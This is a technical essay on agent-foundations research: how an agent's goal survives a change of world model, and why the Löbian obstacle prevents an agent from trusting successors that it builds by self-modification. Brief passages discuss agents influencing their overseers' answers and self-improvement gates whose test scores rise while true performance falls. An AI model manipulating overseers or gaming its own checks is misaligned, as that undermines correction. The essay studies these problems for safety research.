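In the example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best mapping found in ten runs was:

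| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The answer looks less secure because the old utilities fit the goals "stand at the right-hand end" and "stand three steps from the left-hand end" equally well. These are the same place with four squares but not with five. The method chooses the first goal because the wall and the sensors match, regardless of which one the programmer meant.

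The middle square is a bigger problem. If the old goal had been to stand on square 2, the new middle square would be worth 0.503, and the agent would give up a guaranteed place there for a 60 per cent chance of reaching the new square 2. The 0.503 comes from fitting five squares to four. It is not the probability of any fact, because the agent may know exactly where it is standing. The fit is poor at the middle square. Stepping right from there certainly takes the agent to square 4, but translating that step into the old model and back gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 about 0.50.

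De Blanc's search also found several local optima, mappings that no small change would improve. Unlimited computing power would make it possible to find the best mapping overall, but two mappings can tie for best. The corridor is symmetrical, so if the best mapping is lopsided, its mirror image scores equally well. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones.

Sometimes no method could recover the right translation from the old goal, because the old goal never distinguished the cases that the new model does. Redrawing the goal's categories is then partly a decision about what to value. Arbital's example is carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The definition of the diamond maximizer covers this case by allowing any number of neutrons, but a programmer who had never heard of neutrons could not have specified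 that. Arbital compares the problem to deciding how much chimpanzees matter once we think of a person as a brain made of parts, some of which chimpanzees share.

### When two models must share a concept

De Blanc's method looks for the best match between two models but doesn't establish that a good match exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that one must exist under certain conditions. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains X₁ and X₂ with unobserved quantities, called latent variables, which may be quite different for the two agents.

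Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. It must mediate between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent once its value is known, so it accounts for everything they have in common. It must also be redundant, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out its value. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural, because any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to work it out, and distant portions are almost independent once it is known.

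The theorem assumes that both agents' latents mediate. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from X₁ or from X₂ and always gets the same answer. Fixing the value of Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so Alice's two calculations are independent as well. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each mediates trivially. Alice's latent can be a function of each only if it is redundant.

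The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always match, and knowing the first leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the second. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

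For the diamond program, X₁ and X₂ could be two pieces of one crystal. An agent could learn what the crystal is made of from either piece. Once it knew that and other shared properties, such as temperature, the remaining details of the two pieces should be almost independent. "Made of diamond" would then be part of an approximately natural latent. An agent that moved from atoms to quantum fields would keep this information, provided that its new model predicted both pieces equally well and explained what they have in common. This improves on the corridor, where nothing guaranteed that the old concept would survive.

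But somebody still has to find the two pieces of crystal in the agent's model, and an opaque program outputs only predicted sensor readings. Using two pictures as X₁ and X₂ would bring back the webcam problem, because two forged pictures can have the same things in common as two real ones. Natural latents also do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell say that even where they do, the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

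Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea from a single concept to a system of concepts. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. The clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of those questions, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. It therefore helps to put material that several answers share into its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that two systems organised nearly perfectly in this way must have approximately corresponding concepts. *A summary of condensation* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case.

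Such good organisation is not always possible, even approximately, and Demski notes that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat calls for less artificial examples than the dice used so far. In a picture of a tree, for instance, the tree and its branches may be too close in size for the present conditions to separate them. For a random walk, Eisenstat expects a weaker result, in which a few concepts in one model together determine each concept in the other.

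### Do learned models already contain the concept?

The most direct objection is that nobody would define diamond by hand. A commenter on Arbital's page called the problem an artifact of the toy example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write out a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. The commenter argued that a system that learned what a "programmer" is from experience could use the same process to work out what a programmer is under a new physical theory, and added that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had independently made much the same response. The commenter still agreed that getting agents to care about the outside world is a real problem.

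There is good evidence that learned concepts tend to converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a few examples, so babies must already have candidate meanings in mind. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and researchers have successfully merged parts of different networks. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, describes how one might use this convergence to change an AI's goal, by finding the component that serves as its utility function and replacing it with the users' values, expressed in the AI's concepts.

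Some recent theorems help explain the convergence. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that two models of the same data must share their latent concepts if the classes in the data are varied enough. Some of these concepts match one to one, and the rest match only as a group. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives conditions under which a language model's internal representation is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the underlying concepts. One condition is that the text almost completely determines which concepts apply.

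A concept good enough for recognising diamonds may still not be good enough for maximising them. If an agent compares a trillion plans and its learned concept misjudges only one in a billion, it misjudges a thousand plans. If one of those scores higher than the best plan for making real diamond, the agent chooses it. High average accuracy gives little protection, because a search for the highest score selects for errors that raise the score, and a more powerful search examines more plans. The theorems do not rule this out, because they describe models of a given body of data, and an agent that rebuilds the world creates situations unlike any in that data. In those situations, it may also be unclear whether a concept applies at all.

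This argument is strongest against an agent that searches very widely and acts on a single fixed score. Arbital suggests that when several interpretations of "diamond" fit the evidence but lead to different plans, the agent should ask its programmers which one they meant. The agent would then need a way to identify its programmers, which may raise the same problem again, and it must have no incentive to influence their answer.

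## Why an agent cannot prove its own kind of reasoning sound

An agent with a well-specified goal can still build a successor that pursues a different one. One safeguard is to let the agent change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that works this way.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. It generates candidate programs along with proofs about them, until it proves a "target theorem" of the form

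utility of switching to the candidate now > utility of leaving the present program running.

The machine then runs the candidate, which may overwrite everything, the searcher included.

Leaving the present program running means continuing to search, so the right-hand side of this rule already takes into account any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch the machine makes is better than waiting for another one, provided that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. In general, the argument also needs the system to be sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, because a consistent system can still prove false statements.

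Schmidhuber accepted that even with unlimited computing power the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. This did not seem a serious loss, since people could not do much with such improvements either. He thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is valuable only if the rewrites it finds are good, so the machine would have to prove that proofs it has not yet found will lead to good rewrites.

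### The parent's argument

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents isolates this step in a much simpler model. A parent and its successor share a goal G and a theory T, a formal system of axioms and rules. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Each agent takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action achieves G. Otherwise it does nothing, which is assumed to be harmless. In his post announcing the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky concedes that this is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defends the model by comparing it with perfect chess on a computer of unlimited power.

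Suppose the parent is considering a successor that follows the same rule. Let b be any action the successor might take. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor takes b only if it has found a proof in T that b achieves G. (The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.)
2. So if the successor takes b, then T proves that b achieves G.
3. If T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G.
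4. So if the successor takes b, then b achieves G.
5. This holds for every b, so it is safe to build the successor.

The problem is line 3, which belongs to the soundness schema, the family of statements "if T proves φ, then φ is true", one for each sentence φ. The parent would not need line 3 for an action whose proof it had seen, because it could check that proof itself. But the Vingean principle rules out predicting the successor's particular actions, so the parent has to trust proofs it has never seen. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests that one way to avoid this is to let the successor prove theorems but not act on them.

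### Löb's theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent theory T cannot prove its own consistency if T is at least as strong as PA and a program can list its axioms. T therefore cannot prove the whole soundness schema, because the schema implies that T is consistent.

Here □φ means "T proves φ", → means "if … then", and ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥. This is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, the soundness schema's instance for ⊥, so T cannot prove that instance.

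However, a parent needs the schema only for statements about its goal. Gödel's theorem does not directly exclude those instances, but Martin Löb's 1955 theorem does, because if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

The proof relies on three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that T can carry out.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
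- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ, because T can carry out the reasoning behind (a).

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself, which logicians construct much as a program can contain its own text. T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ, which means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). If L is true, then a proof of L would make φ true. This is half of the definition of L.
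2. □(L → (□L → φ)). Line 1 has a proof, by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → φ). If L has a proof, then so does "if L has a proof, φ is true", by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). If L has a proof, and "L has a proof" has one too, then φ has a proof, by (b) again.
5. □L → □□L. If L has a proof, then "L has a proof" has one too, by (c).
6. □L → □φ. If L has a proof, then so does φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ. If L has a proof, then φ is true, from line 6 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
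8. L. Line 7 is the other side of the equivalence that defines L, so L is true.
9. □L. T has just proved L, so L has a proof, by (a).
10. φ. L has a proof, and by line 7 that makes φ true.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 7. If φ is ⊥, Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove ⊥. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes logics of belief that avoid Löb's theorem by lacking at least one ingredient of the proof, but any theory as strong as PA has them all.

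By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove line 3 for an action b only if it can already prove that b achieves G. The Löbian obstacle is that, to approve the successor this way, the parent would need such a proof for every action open to the successor, which would make the successor's own proofs redundant.

T may be sound despite this obstacle, and people may have good reasons to think so. They could add T's soundness schema to T as axioms, but the resulting stronger theory could not prove its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved its own soundness schema would prove every sentence and so be inconsistent.

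### The descending chain

However, a parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. PA+1 is PA together with every statement of the form "for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)". This version of the soundness schema covers statements about a variable number. PA+2 adds the corresponding statements about PA+1, and PA+3 adds those about PA+2.

An agent that reasons in PA+3 can prove line 3 for a successor that reasons in PA+2, and so can build it. That successor can build one that reasons in PA+1, which can build one that reasons in PA. The last agent cannot approve any successor that reasons in PA, so the chain ends there unless later agents reason in theories weaker than PA.

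Each generation also loses some mathematics. Goodstein sequences are an example. Each one starts with a whole number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also in powers of 2, so that 4 becomes 2^2. The next number comes from changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1. That number is written in powers of 3 in the same way, then every 3 becomes a 4 and 1 is subtracted, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it gives 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has over 121 million digits.

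Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof uses the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2, and later ω·2, ω², ω^ω and beyond. At each step of the sequence, replace the current base with ω:

- 4 = 2^2 becomes ω^ω.
- 26 = 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 = 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1.

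Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, and subtracting 1 always lowers it. The ordinals are well-ordered, so no sequence of them can decrease forever. The Goodstein sequence must therefore stop, and it can stop only at 0.

PA can prove that the sequence from any particular number reaches 0, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove this for all numbers at once. PA+1 can, because PA proves that, for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0, and the extra axioms of PA+1 let it conclude that every one of these sequences does reach 0.

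Suppose an agent may switch on only machines that are certain to stop, and someone offers it a machine that runs the Goodstein sequence of any number a user types in. A parent that reasons in PA+1 can approve the machine, but a successor that reasons in PA cannot. Few engineering problems need mathematics of this strength, so an agent might tolerate the loss for a few generations. A more serious problem is that the chain of successors ends.

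Starting with more layers only postpones the end. PA with a billion layers lasts for a billion generations. PA+ω, which combines all the finite layers, can prove PA+n sound for any particular n. An agent that reasons in PA+ω can therefore choose as large an n as it likes for its successor, but that choice limits the number of generations that follow. From PA+(ω·2), the next step down is to some PA+(ω+k), and after at most k more steps the chain reaches PA+ω or lower. Each theory in the chain has a smaller ordinal than the one before, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must be finite, which is also why Goodstein sequences end.

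The same is true of chains built in other ways, if each theory has to prove enough about the next. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) considers theories that extend ACA₀, a version of PA that also describes sets of numbers. It proves that no endless chain of such theories exists in which each theory is sound, and proves the next one sound, for statements that begin "for every set of numbers". *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) gives a short proof, which adds to ACA₀ the claim that such a chain exists. The resulting theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and the claim is false.

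Endless chains exist when each theory has to prove less about the next. Pakhomov and Walsh note that there are endless chains of sound theories in which each proves only that the next is consistent, though all known examples are artificial. Consistency would not be enough for the parent, since a consistent theory may still prove that an action achieves G when it does not. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), there are also endless chains in which each theory proves the next one sound for statements of the form "this search will eventually succeed". For statements one step more complex, no program can list such a chain. Some proposed ways round the obstacle also use artificial theories.

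### Why faster proof search does not help

A search can find only proofs that exist, and by Löb's theorem, T has no proof of line 3 for an action b unless it also has a proof that b achieves G. A parent therefore cannot use this argument to approve a successor that reasons in T, even if the successor differs from the parent only in speed. A very fast successor that reasons in PA cannot make up for the lost layers either, because the proof about all Goodstein sequences does not exist in PA.

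The Gödel machine has slightly more freedom, because it only has to compare two programs. Suppose it considers replacing one sorting method with another that always gives the same output. If the new code provably leads to the same actions at the same times, the machine can prove that the change does no harm without assuming that its proofs are sound. Schmidhuber describes a variant that accepts changes that are only as good as the current code. But if the new method saves time, and the machine uses that time to find and act on more proofs, it must show that acting on them is beneficial, which requires line 3 again.

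### A separate proof for each modification

A natural objection is that each modification could come with its own proof of safety. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, proposed this in late 2013 in the comments on Muehlhauser's post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. Steinhardt imagined a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and calculates its utility. To replace the function that chooses actions, the program would need a proof that the new function eventually yields higher utility at every step than the old one.

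No program can decide this correctly for every possible replacement. But Steinhardt pointed out that the agent chooses which replacements to consider, so it can choose ones that are easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, work out which groups can lead to which, and check every case. The rule would reject some modifications that are safe but can't be proved safe, but Steinhardt did not think this was very restrictive.

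Benja Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this strategy, and that the difficulty appears one generation later. Suppose AI₁ wants to build AI₂, which will also demand a proof of safety before it builds AI₃. To show that AI₂ is safe, AI₁ has to show that whatever AI₂ builds will be safe. AI₁ knows that AI₂ will have a proof in T that AI₃ is safe. But to conclude that AI₃ will be safe, AI₁ must assume that whatever T proves is true, which is line 3 again.

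AI₁ can avoid that assumption by checking AI₃'s code in detail, but only if it already knows the design. Fallenstein gave the example of the millionth AI in the series, whose immediate predecessor is far more intelligent than AI₁ and uses design principles AI₁ could not understand. AI₁ would need a general argument that each AI builds only safe AIs because a safe AI built it. Fallenstein added that Steinhardt seemed to rely on the same reasoning to conclude that AI₁ was safe. Steinhardt was not convinced that they would reason this way.

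The Löbian obstacle is easy to confuse with a limit on automated gates, such as a test suite that approves or rejects an AI agent's changes to its own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof is another diagonal argument, using a candidate program that performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Allowing the gate to make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time does not remove the limit.

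This theorem does not rule out Steinhardt's rule, which deliberately rejects some improvements. But Löb's theorem still prevents even a gate this cautious from using the parent's argument to approve a successor that keeps the same gate. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can work perfectly if it tests each candidate on a finite list for a limited time, but only as measured by that limited test. They construct a series of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls.

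Steinhardt objected more broadly that nobody had shown a real AI would need to reason like the parent. People predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and programmers routinely prove useful facts about programs. He asked for concrete examples, but Fallenstein could offer only toy models because nobody knew how to write a real AI of the relevant kind. Paul Christiano, whose work on probabilistic logic had come up in the discussion, replied that people's ability to reason this way does not explain how they do it. No known formal framework captured the thought that "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

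In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein argues for using proofs mainly because an AI might have to keep its goals through billions of rewrites. A risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would give those goals a 99 per cent chance of surviving one billion rewrites. Yudkowsky argues in his post that proofs suit such long chains because, if the axioms are true, the risk of error does not build up from step to step.

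Steinhardt had suggested using martingales instead, a statistical tool that can limit total risk over very long periods even when every step involves chance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. It divides a fixed allowance for error among all the rewrites, so if the tests are valid, the probability of ever accepting a rewrite that is not an improvement stays below a chosen limit.

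But such tests need relevant data. Fallenstein had already objected that no experiment could show how an early rewrite would behave once the AI had become superintelligent and spread through the solar system.

Steinhardt agreed with Fallenstein's account of their main disagreement. Steinhardt thought the example of human reasoning made it likely that some similar method could avoid the limits set by Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for self-modification. Fallenstein thought this was possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would find such a method without looking for it.

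## Attempts to restore an agent's trust in its successors' proofs

Fallenstein and several colleagues looked for such a method, and most of their proposals date from 2013. The simplest idea is to add line 3 to the parent's axioms, but a theory with such an axiom about itself is inconsistent. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a simple example to argue that the problem goes beyond formal proofs, because an agent with this much trust in its successor can make a terrible decision.

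### The procrastination paradox

An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each time step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its successor is an exact copy in exactly the same situation. The agent waits if it can prove that somebody will still press the button, and otherwise presses it at once. If it trusts its successor's proofs, it can reason as follows:

1. If the agent waits, its successor will either press the button or wait too.
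2. If the successor presses the button, the goal is achieved.
3. If the successor waits, it has a proof that somebody will press the button later.
4. Whatever the successor proves is true, so somebody will press the button later.
5. Either way somebody presses the button, so the agent can wait.

Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* gives a parable with the same structure, in which infinitely many mathematicians have each "proved" a theorem by citing their advisor's proof.

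Step 4 is the same as line 3 of the parent's argument. An agent that reasons in PA, or in the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), cannot take this step, so it finds no proof that waiting is safe, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle, and that a good way around the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

Some commenters on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, doubted that the paradox matters. One pointed out that the reasoning is an induction with no base case. With finitely many agents, the last one has no successor and has to press the button. Another thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite problems, since so many methods of reasoning fail on them. Someone replied that people immediately see that somebody has to press the button, even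 in the infinite case, so a formal system that does not reach this conclusion has not captured how people reason.

Discounting might also remove the paradox, because if late events count for very little, an agent loses value by delaying endlessly. But this changes the goal. The post's author asked whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted for some finite time and then died could ever be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Anyone who answers no cannot discount the distant future in this way.

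### An endless sequence of theories

The first construction in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft gives each agent a different theory. The first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and so on without end. Each Tₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, although it looks circular because each theory depends on the next. Stiennon reports their result in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

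No theory in the sequence has its own soundness schema as an axiom, so Löb's theorem does not immediately apply, but this version still fails. Adding 1 to every index in a proof of a contradiction in T₀ would give a proof of a contradiction in T₁. T₀ can prove this, and its axioms imply that T₁ is consistent. T₀ therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent this by adding a condition to the axioms. Logicians can give every possible proof a code number. Let ψ(n) mean "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and let □ₙφ mean "Tₙ proves φ". The axioms that Tₙ adds to PA are now

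ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by decoding n and checking it, so each agent can still use line 3 for its successor. But raising the indices in a proof now replaces ψ(n) with ψ(n+1). To prove that this always works, T₀ would have to prove that ψ holds for every number. This would mean proving that ZFC is consistent, which T₀ cannot do.

However, T₀ proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. This is because adding the assumption that ZFC is consistent to T₀ would make the index-raising argument work again and produce a contradiction. An agent that reasons in T₀ would therefore approve a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, confident that the search will end.

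The procrastination paradox also defeats this construction. Each Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ sound for every statement, including "somebody will press the button", so every agent in the sequence can take step 4 and wait.

A better condition would not solve the problem. A theory is 2-consistent if it never contradicts a true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a program can check the rest for any given x and y. No program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. If one theory in an endless chain of full trust were 2-consistent, all the later ones would be too, so a program could not list the chain. Every theory in an endless chain of full trust that a program can list must therefore prove some false statement.

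Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, examine whether this limit also applies to sequences that no program can list. For sequences that a halting oracle could list, the answer depends on how the sequence presents its theories. The limit still holds if the sequence gives a program for each theory's axioms and each theory proves that there is a next one. But endless sequences of 2-consistent theories exist if the sequence only has to determine which sentences are axioms of which theory.

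### Trust limited to prohibitions

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein found a sequence of theories that prove only true statements. As Fallenstein explains in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, each Tₙ adds just one axiom to PA:

ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If the goal is to prevent something, the consistency of a successor's theory is enough to trust its proofs. Suppose the goal is never to destroy the world, and a program can calculate whether the world still exists at any given time. If a successor's action would destroy the world at time t, PA could prove this by running the calculation up to t. Any proof in Tₙ₊₁ that the action never destroys the world would then contradict a theorem of PA. So if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the successor's proofs that an action is safe are correct. Löb's theorem does not block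 this argument, because each theory proves only the next one's consistency, not its own.

The proof that T₀ is consistent has two parts:

- Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false. The extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on up to T₀. ZFC can prove that all these theories are consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
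- Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC could check the proof of the contradiction, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and the same follows for every later theory.

This sequence avoids the procrastination paradox. No finite calculation could refute "Somebody will press the button at some time." The agent therefore cannot take step 4 for that statement, so it presses the button. It also cannot use this argument to delegate the task of making something happen at some unspecified time.

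This sequence of theories has two smaller drawbacks. An agent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent, but PA cannot prove in one general statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showing that this limit applies to every such sequence that a program can list. Each theory also proves slightly less than the one before it, although Fallenstein shows that mathematical strength, as measured by ordinals, stops falling after finitely many steps.

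Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise reward. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later ones count for less, the agent can make this comparison using finite calculations:

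1. Add up the suggestion's discounted rewards until some time, and assume a perfect reward at every later step.
2. Add up the fallback's discounted rewards until some time, and assume no reward afterwards.
3. Check that the first total is at least as large as the second.

The suggestion is at least as good as the fallback exactly when this check succeeds for every choice of the two times. A single failure would refute this claim, so it has the same form as "never destroy the world", and the agent can trust its successor's proofs of it. This works only if a program can calculate the expected rewards.

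### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second construction uses the same theory for every agent. The theory has a new symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number, but no axiom specifies which one. Its version of the soundness schema is

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

In other words, if κ is positive and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose each agent approves actions that it can prove safe for κ steps. If its successor has proved that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1. Adding the parent's own step brings the total back to κ. The parent's argument therefore works as long as κ is positive.

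Löb's theorem would apply if the theory could prove κ > 0, because the theory would then prove its own consistency. But it cannot prove κ > 0, because all its axioms are true when κ is 0. By induction, the theory is also consistent with κ being any larger whole number. If its axioms are true when κ is n, then so are its theorems, and this makes the new axioms true when κ is n + 1.

The theory avoids the procrastination paradox because its theorems are true for every value of κ, so it cannot prove that somebody will press a button that nobody ever presses. However, κ has no obvious meaning for the agent. People outside the system can see that κ could be as large as they like, but the agent cannot even prove that κ is at least 1.

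### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related idea in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. They added a rule of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" to HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They built on earlier work that defined a copy of HOL inside HOL. They call the copy inner HOL and the original outer HOL.

The rule rests on two computer-checked results. The first, a soundness theorem from the earlier work, shows that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. A model is an interpretation of a theory's terms that makes its axioms true. The second shows that, in one particular model, statements of inner HOL mean the same as their counterparts in outer HOL. An algorithm proves this for each statement, working upwards from its smallest parts. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, and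 therefore true in outer HOL.

Gödel's theorem still applies, so Fallenstein and Kumar need an extra assumption for their rule, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building sets cannot reach it from smaller ones. Set theorists often study this assumption, but ZFC cannot prove it if ZFC is consistent. Inner HOL cannot use the assumption to justify a further copy of itself, so the rule works for only one generation.

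To lessen this problem, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals and use a version of parametric polymorphism they call model polymorphism, which lets the model of inner HOL differ slightly at each time step. People could then apply the rule repeatedly to verify that a program keeps a safety property while it replaces itself, including the part that does the replacing.

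### A logic of assertibility

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* begins with a machine that may take an action once it has proved a sentence φ. An assistant that reasons in the same theory reports that it has proved φ. By Löb's theorem, the machine cannot conclude from this report that φ is true, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

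An obvious remedy is to let the machine act on "φ is provable" as well as on φ. But the machine might prove "either φ is true or φ is provable" without being able to prove either half, and the new rule would not cover this case. Weaver instead uses assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Writing A(φ) for "φ is assertible", the logic includes

φ → A(φ)

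but not the converse, A(φ) → φ. It also does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. Whenever φ would permit an action, A(φ) permits it too.

Such a theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Its axioms include a statement that its other axioms are assertible, and every step of a proof preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the theory never infers φ from "φ is provable". If the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the new theory never proves that a false statement about numbers is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on for any fixed number of layers.

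This solves the assistant's problem, but it isn't enough when the successor can act. Each time an agent reasons about its successor's proofs, it adds a layer of assertibility. Weaver therefore lets the first agent act once it has proved that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over. Its successor needs κ₂ layers, and so on, with each κ one larger than the next. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because they would have to decrease forever, but any finite set of the equations has a solution, so the theory is still consistent.

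The guarantee about false statements covers only a fixed number of layers, and the κs have no fixed values. Weaver's argument also requires only that the successor take some permitted action, which can include activating another successor. It therefore seems to allow agents to keep delegating forever without any of them achieving the goal, much as in the procrastination paradox.

### Probabilities in place of truth

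Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in this theorem. They replaced truth with a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. It obeys a reflection principle:

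if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to every correct statement that one of its own values lies strictly between two given numbers.

To see how this avoids a contradiction, let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the reflection principle would assign G probability 1, contradicting the assumption. P(G) must therefore equal 1, which means P assigns probability 1 to G even though G is false.

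The reflection principle also gives probability 1 to "P(G) > 0.99", "P(G) > 0.999" and so on. P therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is below 1, but by less than any ordinary positive number. This infinitesimal error keeps P consistent, because the reflection principle uses strict inequalities and never requires P to describe its own values exactly.

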